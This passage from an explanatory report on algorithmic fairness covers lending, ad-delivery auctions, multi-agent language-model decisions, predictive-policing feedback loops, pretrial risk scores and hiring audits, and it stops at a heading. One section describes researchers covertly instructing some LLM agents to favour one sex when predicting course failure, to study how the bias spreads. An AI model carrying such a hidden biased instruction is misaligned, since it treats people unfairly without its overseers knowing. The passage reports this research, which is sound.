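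A more practical concern is that some people apply to fewer lenders than others. If 20 lenders each approve 30% of applicants independently, someone who applies to all of them has a 99.9% chance of getting a loan, compared with 66% for someone who applies to three. In *Systemic Fairness*, Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023) simulated a loan market and measured the gap between a disadvantaged group and everyone else in the share of creditworthy people who got loans. The gap was smaller with two lenders than with either alone, because people rejected by one could apply to the other. With 20 lenders, the gap widened when members of the disadvantaged group applied to only three, chosen at random, and narrowed again when they chose their three from the more lenient half.

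Two lenders' biases could also partly cancel out. When one set a higher bar for the disadvantaged group and the other for everyone else, the gap was smaller than when both were biased in the same direction. The simulation used an invented market and gave the disadvantaged group lower creditworthiness from the start, so these results show what can happen rather than how often it does. They agree with Dwork and Ilvento's conclusion that testing parts separately can mislead in either direction, since unfair parts may also combine into a fair system.

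### What audits of ad delivery found

Lambrecht and Tucker's science-careers ad resembles the job-ad example if they are right that other advertisers outbid it for female viewers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) lists two other possible causes of a skewed audience: the platform's predictions of who will find an ad relevant, and differences in how much groups engage with ads in general.

Facebook's auction shows how predictions can matter. Its owner, Meta, ranks the ads competing for each user by total value:

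total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click for a job ad, and the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Leaving ad quality aside, showing the ad is worth 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. A rival ad worth 2.5 cents for everyone would then win the auctions for women but not those for men, so only men would see the job ad.

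Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors with the first method for isolating the platform's contribution to skew in who sees an ad. Researchers run two ads at the same time for the same audience. Both ads face the same competition for women's attention, so if one reaches more women, the platform's choices are the likely reason. Ali and co-authors found skews by sex and race. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), Basileal Imana and others showed in 2021 that the platform's choices can reproduce the sex divisions of particular occupations regardless of which audience the advertiser selects.

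These findings support the output view less directly than the auction example does. An engineer with access to the click-prediction model could test it alone and see that it predicted different click rates for men and women on the same job ad. If the model had learned those rates from past clicks, the input view would explain much of the skew. Testing a single bidder's rule would not reveal outbidding, which depends on how the bidders' rules interact.

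Facebook staff wrote in *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) that individual models "may be the wrong level at which to impose substantive requirements of fairness". The following year Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US government. It paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the system monitors who sees each ad and changes the bidding when that audience differs from the eligible audience. If too many men see an ad, it slows delivery to men or speeds up delivery to women. This corrects the result of the whole auction without requiring anyone to identify which part caused the skew.

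### How well Meta's correction works

The settlement measures skew by comparing each group's share of an ad's impressions, meaning the times it appeared on someone's screen, with that group's share among eligible users:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum includes every group. If equal numbers of women and men were eligible for the invented job ad, women would make up a third of its audience instead of half, and the variance would be 16.7%. Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated race for 81% of those ads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, court oversight lasts until June 27, 2026.

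Meta's paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reported significant improvements in simulations and live tests. Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test on real ads. They bought each ad twice, once with the correction and once without, and showed the copies to separate but similar audiences of North Carolina voters. They switched the correction on by declaring ads for products such as hair care, golf and insurance to be housing ads.

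All 18 uncorrected ads in the comparison by race had a variance above 10%. With the correction, all 18 fell below 10%, and 15 fell below 5%. Variance by sex was already under 5% without the correction for 15 of another 18 ads, so there was little to correct. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads, which automatically makes those ads look close to the target. But the estimate doesn't explain why ads for golf and for hair products ended up with such similar audiences.

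On average, corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. The team also studied a hair-product ad that the platform would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, the correction made the audience more balanced, but both groups saw less of the ad. Imana and colleagues avoided this loss by dividing a campaign's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

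Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to have much less effect. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without correction, 43–44% Black when the ad was declared as housing, and still 55–60% Black when it was declared as a job or credit ad. This comparison used only one ad, repeated on three audiences, but it fits with other evidence of skewed job ads. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at a Dutch women's rights organisation, said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026) that a ruling by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had confirmed sex discrimination in how Meta shows job ads. The campaign group Global Witness had earlier placed real vacancies on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording, and the platform still showed them selectively by sex.

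Even full compliance with the settlement could leave people worse off, because the settlement counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad has a variance of zero if 100 men each see it once and one woman sees it 100 times.

### Language models that decide together

Companies increasingly combine several language models as "agents" that exchange messages before reaching a decision. In an auction the components only compete, but these agents can also change one another's answers. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion changes the fairness of financial predictions.

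The study used ten models that were current in 2025, from five companies, as agents in groups, nearly all of three. Twelve groups predicted whether each of 488 people in a US dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Eight groups predicted whether each of 763 German bank customers was a credit risk. Groups discussed their answers in two formats. In "Memory", agents read everyone's answers and suggested refinements in turn. In "Collective Refinement", each agent drafted an answer alone and then revised it after reading the others' drafts. Discussion ended when all agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, the last agent's answer counted.

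The main fairness metric was the difference in accuracy between men and women. The paper highlights these groups from the income task:

| Members | Members' accuracy gaps | Memory | Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

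The group with Mistral Nemo had a larger gap than any of its members, while the group with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller gap than any of its members. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict how a group will behave from how its members behave, and that companies must test the group itself.

But 488 records are too few to give confidence in such small differences. Women make up about a third of the full dataset, so the sample probably contained about 160 women and 330 men. The increase from 0.115, the largest gap among the members, to 0.136 could come from three or four extra errors on one sex. The standard error of a single gap is about 0.035, which is larger than the increase.

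That figure is too pessimistic for comparing a group with its member, since both judged the same people and many of their errors coincide. Only records that one got right and the other got wrong can change the difference between their gaps. If d is the share of such records, the standard error of the change is roughly

√(d/160 + d/330)

With d at 5%, this is 0.0215, almost exactly the size of the increase. The increase would reach two standard errors only if the group and Mistral Nemo differed on about six records or fewer. Few pairs of models agree that closely. GPT-4.1 was right on 80.5% of the records and Mistral Nemo on 77.5%, so those two differed on at least 15. The paper also picked this group out of twelve because its result was striking, which makes chance a more likely explanation.

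Other measurements of the same group were mixed. Its gap in precision was smaller than any member's, at 0.108 and 0.117 compared with 0.143 to 0.211. On the German records, its accuracy gap was within the range of its members', though under Memory its gap in true positive rates was larger than any member's. The prompts also differed in that single models were told to answer without reasoning, while agents in a discussion were asked to give reasons. Some of any change might therefore come from giving reasons rather than from other agents' influence.

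Across all the comparisons, discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly, with a median fall of about 3% for income and 8% for credit. In a small share of them, however, the gap grew substantially. On the income records, the 95th percentile was an increase of 38% and the 99th percentile an increase of 129%.

The long tail is weaker evidence of emergence than it looks, because the paper compares each group with each of its members separately. GPT-4o mini, which had an accuracy gap of only 0.052, was in a group with two models whose gaps were 0.108 and 0.142. The group's gaps of 0.121 and 0.117 were more than double GPT-4o mini's but lay between those of the other two. The paper's tenfold increases have a similar source. Grok 4 had a precision gap of 0.023, and its group reached 0.256 under Memory, which was still below Claude Sonnet 4's 0.277. Such increases could occur even if the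 group only blended its members' tendencies, though a bank that replaced its fairest model with a group would still have good reason to worry about them.

### Stereotypes and planted bias in groups of agents

Two other studies produced larger effects by changing how the agents interact. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked four agents questions whose correct answer was "unknown" and whose other answers expressed stereotypes. The agents answered, discussed the question and answered again. The researchers gave each agent a social identity in some trials and varied whether the agents cooperated, debated or competed.

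The "robustness" score is the share of discussions that end without a stereotyped answer from any agent. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.864 alone when it had an identity that conflicted with others in the question. Groups scored 0.843 when cooperating, 0.776 when debating and 0.267 when competing. These scores aren't directly comparable with the single agent's, because a group fails if any of its four members gives a stereotyped answer. Four independent agents with the single agent's score would all avoid stereotyped answers only 56% of the time (0.864⁴). Groups that cooperated or debated therefore did better than four independent agents would have, although they scored lower than the single agent. Only competing groups did clearly worse, and the instruction to compete may account for some of that.

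Comparing groups of the same size avoids this problem. Five cooperating agents based on Llama-3.1-70B had a robustness of 0.707 when each could read all the others' answers and 0.839 when they communicated along a chain. The models and the number of agents were the same, so the difference must come from who could read whose answers. This is better evidence that interaction matters than the comparison with a single agent.

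Nguyen and colleagues mostly waited for stereotypes to appear. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead planted a bias by secretly instructing some agents to favour female or male students in borderline cases when predicting who would fail a course. Their score measures how far the predicted failure rates moved in the intended direction, compared with the same system without the instruction. If the favoured group's rate falls by 5 points and the other group's rises by 3, the score is 0.08.

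In the most complex system tested, one agent explained patterns in the data and another made predictions. A conventional statistical model made its own prediction, and a judge agent decided only when the two predictions disagreed. With Gemini 3 on the mathematics data, biasing only the explainer towards female students produced a score of 0.103, biasing only the predictor produced 0.077, and biasing only the judge produced 0.008. These add up to 0.188, but biasing all three agents at once produced 0.366.

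The design suggests why. A biased judge has little effect if few cases reach it, and an unbiased judge can overrule a biased predictor. When both have the same bias, the predictor sends more disputed cases to a judge that will agree with it. An auditor who tested the judge with an unbiased predictor would have found the judge almost harmless.

Wu and colleagues present this extra amplification as a general pattern, but their table doesn't support that. In the same condition, the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects for only two of the five models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 the excess was 0.033, close to the reported uncertainty of the individual scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6+, the combined effect was smaller than the sum. Because the researchers introduced the bias themselves, the experiment shows that the harm a biased component does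 can depend heavily on the components around it, but not that interaction can create unfairness without a biased component.

### Could someone predict the unfairness from the parts?

A defender of the input view can object that the unfairness in these cases would be predictable with a good enough model of the parts and their connections. Anyone who knew both advertisers' bidding rules could work out that the job ad would reach 40% of women and 80% of men. An engineer who understood when the judge agent intervenes could have guessed that two biased agents would do more damage together.

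This is correct for the auction, but the output view requires only that separate tests of the parts would miss the unfairness. A test of the employer's bidding would show that it treats women and men equally. A test of the household-goods company's bidding would show that it bids for likely customers, but nothing about jobs. Predicting the unfairness requires knowing both companies' bidding rules and the rule for choosing a winner, and the employer normally knows only its own bidding rule.

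The college example shows why testing each office separately cannot establish whether the combined system is fair. If 25 students in each group had received both a place and aid, the result would have been equal, but each office's selection rates would have been the same as in the unequal case. An investigator could distinguish the two cases by matching the offices' decisions student by student, but that would mean examining the combined system.

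Agents that exchange messages change their answers when they see the others' messages, so matching records is not enough. An investigator would need to know how each model responds to every message it might receive, and at present the practical way to find out is to run the discussion.

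## How do a system's decisions and its users produce unfairness after deployment?

Once a system is in use, its decisions start to shape the records it will later learn from, and people start to act on its outputs. Even a company that ran the whole discussion before release would miss both effects. Developers can simulate them in advance, but only by guessing how people in a city or a courthouse will respond.

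### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software, which uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers, can create the feedback loop that Dobbe and colleagues described. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Imagine a town with two districts, A and B, and one officer. Each recorded crime in A is a red ball in the urn, and each recorded crime in B is a black ball. Every day goes as follows:

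1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer patrols A if the ball is red and B if it is black.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Nothing goes into the urn for the other district, however much crime happens there. The share of red balls is both the software's estimate of district A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district with 60% of the crime should get 60% of the patrols.

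Suppose that the two districts have the same crime rate, so each should get half of the patrols. The share of red balls does settle down over time, but at a level that depends on chance. If the urn starts with r red balls and b black ones, the probability that the share settles near x is proportional to

xʳ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

With one ball of each colour, this expression is the same for every x, so all final shares are equally likely. There is then a 50% chance that one district will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, even though the districts were identical and started with identical records. A few lucky finds in the first weeks create the gap, and the loop preserves it.

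Chance affects the outcome less when there are more starting records. With 300 red balls and 100 black ones, A almost always gets between 70% and 80% of the patrols, although it has only half of the crime. The input view explains this case better, because the error was in the records from the start and the loop only prevents new records from correcting it.

### Unequal crime rates

Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. District B should get 11/21, or 52.4%, of the patrols. Let r and b be the current numbers of red and black balls. The chance that the next ball added is black is

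0.11b / (0.10r + 0.11b)

When 50% of the balls in the urn are black, 52.4% of new balls are black; at 60%, 62.3% are, and at 90%, 90.8% are. A new ball is always more likely to be black than a ball already in the urn, so the black share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will eventually patrol only B, with probability 1.

However, this can take a very long time. If we ignore chance, b grows in proportion to r to the power 1.1. An urn that began with ten balls of each colour would hold about 350 billion balls by the time B's share reached 90%, after more than 3 trillion patrols. In a real town with such similar crime rates, early luck and the starting records would matter far more than the runaway effect.

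The effect happens faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records. PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities were using at the time, learned from a limited period of recent data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They then simulated 1,000 days of patrols in Oakland, California, using data from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They based the starting balls on recorded incidents and the true crime rates on estimates of drug use. The simulation compared the district with the most records, here called the busiest, with two others.

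| | Busiest and second-busiest districts | Busiest and a randomly chosen district |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Busiest district's share of those records | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| Its share of estimated drug use | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Its share of patrols in the long run | 100% | 100% |

The main source of the error differs between the two comparisons. When the other district was the second-busiest, the records overstated the busiest district's share by 5 percentage points and the loop added another 38. When the other district was chosen at random, the records were already wrong by 38 points and the loop added one more. An investigator who saw only the final patrols could not tell whether the records or the loop had caused most of the error.

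### What reported crime and a correction can do

Police records also include crimes that residents report, which they can do regardless of where officers are. These reports limit the runaway effect in the urn model. If they match the true crime rates and carry half the weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6% in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 52.4%. For Oakland's two busiest districts, the formula gives the busier one 59.9% instead of the correct 56.7%. Severe runaway in the urn model therefore requires records that come mostly from patrols. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with a large number of reported crimes.

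Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction, which is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. The more often officers visit a district, the more of its records the police leave out. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10% and officers spend 90 days in A and 10 in B. They find nine crimes in A and one in B. The police then keep each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%, so on average 0.9 records remain from each district. In general, if p is the share of patrols that go to A, the expected numbers of new records per day are

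A: p × (crime rate in A) × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × (crime rate in B) × p

The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both lines, so the new records reflect the true ratio of crime. The police can apply this correction without changing the software, because it only filters the data that goes in. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in 300 simulated runs of one year each. The correction kept PredPol's predictions around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy, whereas they varied wildly from run to run without it.

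The correction repairs the data, as proponents of the input view would recommend, but nobody could have designed it from the records alone, because it requires knowing how often the system sent officers to each district.

The model is a limited guide to real policing, partly because it uses only crime counts, whereas other software may use more information. More importantly, it assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go and that residents report it at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and they warn that their filter might fail without this assumption. The filter corrects only for the bias that comes from where the software sends officers, so if officers arrest people in A for conduct they ignore in B, that difference will remain in the data.

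### A lending rule that equalizes loans and lowers scores

A system's decisions can also change the people it makes decisions about. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to a disadvantaged group's credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness metric. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, so a bank that lends more to a group can lower the group's average score if too many of the new borrowers default.

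In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. If q is the chance that a borrower repays, the expected change in the borrower's score is

75q − 150(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above two-thirds, or about 67%. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. Its expected profit is q − 4(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 80%. People whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80% would benefit on average from loans that the bank doesn't want to make, so a fairness rule could help them. But the rule could also extend loans to people below 67%, who would be worse off on average.

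The following invented example shows how this can happen. Group A is disadvantaged and has 100 members, while group B has 900.

| Chance of repaying | People in A | People in B | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 720 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 90 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 90 | −1.5 | −37.5 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to everyone in the top row, which is 20% of A and 80% of B. The average score in A rises by 20 × 52.5 / 100, or 10.5 points.

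Now a regulator requires equal selection rates. The bank could stop lending to most of its good customers in B, but that would cost it 270 units of profit. It is much cheaper to raise the lending rate in A to 80%, which costs 70 units. The bank then lends to everyone in A with a 90% or 70% chance of repaying and to 40 of the people with a 50% chance. The average change in A is now

(20 × 52.5 + 20 × 7.5 − 40 × 37.5) / 100 = −3

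The bank meets the metric exactly, but the group the rule was meant to help ends up with lower scores. A lending rate of 40% in A would have been best for the group, raising scores by an average of 12 points, and would have cost the bank only 10 units. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the lending rate that most improves the group's scores within a limit on lost profit.

Liu and colleagues also applied their model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, lending to an equal share of each group lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and the average did not fall. Requiring the bank to lend to an equal share of those in each group who would repay did not lower the average in either case. However, they prove that this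 requirement too can raise or lower scores, depending on the population.

These results depend on what counts as a benefit. The model treats a refusal as harmless to the applicant and measures well-being by credit score alone. A loan that pays for a car might help a borrower keep a job even if they later miss payments. The model also covers only one round of lending, and its gain of 75 points and loss of 150 points are assumptions.

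Bias in the bank's data can reverse the conclusion. Liu and colleagues show that fairness metrics are more likely to help when a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. In the example, suppose that the 60 people in A whom the bank puts at 50% really have a 70% chance of repaying. Equal lending rates would then raise the average score in A by 15 points, compared with 10.5 without the rule. A regulator deciding whether to impose the metric would therefore need to know how accurate the data are, which is the question behind the input view. The regulator would also need to know how loans affect borrowers, which the bank's records of past applicants may not show.

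### The same risk score before different judges

In policing and lending, unfairness arises from how a decision affects later data or the people concerned. In many systems, though, the model only advises and a person decides. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a score that Kentucky used to predict whether defendants would miss court or commit a crime before trial. Points came from 12 yes-or-no questions, with 7 points added for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 for a previous misdemeanour conviction, for example. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges saw the category but not the exact score.

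In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which is money a defendant must put up to leave jail. Defendants with the same risk score received the same recommendation. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 142,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk cases, which received no recommendation, to estimate how bail decisions would have changed anyway. Relative to those cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants.

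Before the law, judges treated Black and white defendants at these risk levels about equally. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Differences in risk scores explain only part of the overall racial gap. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

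A statewide gap can appear even if no individual judge follows the recommendation for white defendants and ignores it for Black ones. Suppose two judges each release 30% of defendants of each race without money bail. One sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the other sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants. After a recommendation is introduced, the first judge releases 50% of defendants of each race, while the second still releases 30%. Across both courts, the release rate is now 46% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants.

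Most of Kentucky's gap seems to have arisen in this way. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of the state's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a few counties more than 30% were. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation by about 4 points less. According to Albright, Megan Stevenson had reached a similar conclusion in the first study of the law, published in 2018. Stevenson found no remaining change in racial disparities after allowing each court's practice to change separately.

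It is less clear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that a recommendation protects them from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. That protection may be weaker in racially mixed places. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so some other feature of urban courts could be responsible.

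Judges differed in how much they used the recommendation. The median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. KyPolicy's *Disparate Justice* found that the share of defendants released without having to pay ranged from 5% to 68% across the state's counties.

Besides changing the recommendation, the law required judges to consider the risk category, which some had previously ignored. Albright (2025), in a revised version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that judges had already been using the category in about 80% of cases. For defendants just below the high-risk threshold, the revised estimate is that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, compared with 50% in the earlier draft. The racial gap is therefore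 best described as an effect of the whole law.

Kentucky is strong evidence for the output view's causal claim. An auditor who tested the score before June 2011 would have found that defendants with the same score would receive the same recommendation regardless of race. The new gap was in neither the score nor the recommendation. Most of it came from where defendants lived and which judges changed their practice, and did not require any single judge to treat Black and white defendants differently.

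### How people use scores in experiments

Researchers can run an experiment that gives similar cases to people with and without a risk score, whereas court records can't show what a judge would have decided without the score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, ran such an experiment with workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants predicted how defendants would behave if released before trial, and some also saw a risk model's prediction. The researchers paid participants in a way that rewarded honest predictions.

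*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that participants who saw a model's predictions were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the model alone. They made fewer false positive errors about both Black and white defendants, but the predictions affected the two groups differently when defendants were high-risk. Testing accuracy alone would have shown the improvement but not this difference.

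Scores can also change how much people care about risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that officials usually have to balance risk against other goals. A judge, for example, also has to consider the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. In *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (NeurIPS), Chen reports that in their joint experiments on pretrial release and lending, participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk and showed additional bias.

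Online workers are not judges and don't live with the consequences of their decisions. Advice also often has only modest effects in such studies. In another experiment that *Man and machine* describes, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The review also cites an analysis of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race and ethnicity but reported a shortage of good studies.

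### Recruiters with AI advice

More recent research on hiring shows both harm and benefit from combining people with AI. *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment cited in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions and limited their autonomy. Recruiters whom an employer relies on to catch a model's bias may therefore adopt it themselves.

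Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, used data from a real recruitment platform to compare recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, an AI system that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI system's, and more deliberation made them fairer still. The combination produced the fairest lists, and it worked best when recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for additional candidates.

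The two findings are compatible. A recruiter who can only accept or reject a biased list has few ways to correct it, whereas one who then searches the database can find people the AI missed. But Bogers did not assign recruiters to the three methods at random. Recruiters who used both methods may have been more careful or may have been filling different jobs, so combining the methods may not have caused all of the improvement.

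Better hiring decisions do not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments that compared finalists chosen using information from AI interviews with finalists chosen from résumés. Those chosen using the AI information had a pass rate about 20 percentage points higher in the final interview. The AI ratings helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés contain less information. The higher pass rate is a large gain for the employer, but it doesn't show whether hiring became fairer, because an average can rise while one group falls further behind.

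### When human review narrows a gap

The best evidence that people can correct an unfair model comes from child welfare in Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of neglect to investigate. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites a study of workers who received scores from an algorithm. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. Over four years, the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, they said they considered a family's whole situation and adjusted for what they knew the algorithm could not take into account.

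*Ghosting the Machine* reports that judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. Race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Yet the scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities across Virginia. Sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for other defendants only in the courts that appeared to use the scores most.

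In both cases a person could overrule the score, so human review is not in itself a safeguard. The Pennsylvania workers were correcting for particular weaknesses of the tool, but Virginia's judges varied widely in how they viewed and understood risk assessment, according to earlier research cited in *Ghosting the Machine*. This difference might explain the results, but the two systems also dealt with different decisions and populations.

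An organisation can find out whether its staff widen or narrow the gaps between groups by recording the model's recommendation and the final decision in every case, then comparing the gaps in the recommendations with those in the decisions. This comparison would show that the gap shrank after human review in Pennsylvania and grew in Kentucky. The records don't exist until people have used the system on real cases, which is why there are pilots such as Amsterdam's and legal duties to monitor systems after launch.

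## Why do audits for known biases miss unfair results?

An organisation that records every recommendation and decision still has to choose which groups of people to compare. In a known-bias audit, it chooses them beforehand, usually by characteristics that discrimination law protects. The audit can miss unfair results if the people harmed belong to none of those groups. Even with the right groups, it can miss them if the test cases differ from those the system later handles or if the metric doesn't measure the harm.

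### New York City's Local Law 144

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial products. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

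The auditor compares people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using the categories in which employers already report their workforce to the federal government. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Dividing by the highest rate gives the impact ratio:

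impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the invented employer's model recommended 50% of men (group A) and 32% of women (group B). The impact ratio for women is 0.32/0.50, or 0.64. US agencies use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this result would be a warning. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*. The employer could publish the 0.64 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

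The ratio measures only the tool's recommendations, so it would stay at 0.64 even if the manager interviewed only half of the recommended women.

Comparing the rates at which men and women are hired leaves out everyone who never applied. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders point out in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* that an employer who hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants has equal hiring rates. They also imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. That company can hire men and women at the same rate while in effect holding women to a higher standard.

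The law's list of characteristics omits age, disability and pregnancy, all long-standing grounds of discrimination in hiring. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often left out Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Many tools fall outside the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer who gives the tool's score the same weight as other factors has no duty to audit the tool.

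### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an auditor who had compared only men with women would have reported no problem.

Wright's team had earlier examined 13 audit reports and found that 96% of the 386 ratios in them were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. For the same reason, one low ratio for a small group may be due to chance.

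Missing information is a bigger difficulty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

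Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%), depending on how many of them were selected. Compared with the men's 50%, that gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

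Some audits did not describe the employer's own use of the tool. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers, which may set different cut-off scores, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. When there are too few real records, the auditor may use "test data" instead, as happened in 16% of the audit reports. In some cases, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores treat every group alike on average, so an audit of them reveals nothing about the tool.

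### Compliance and enforcement

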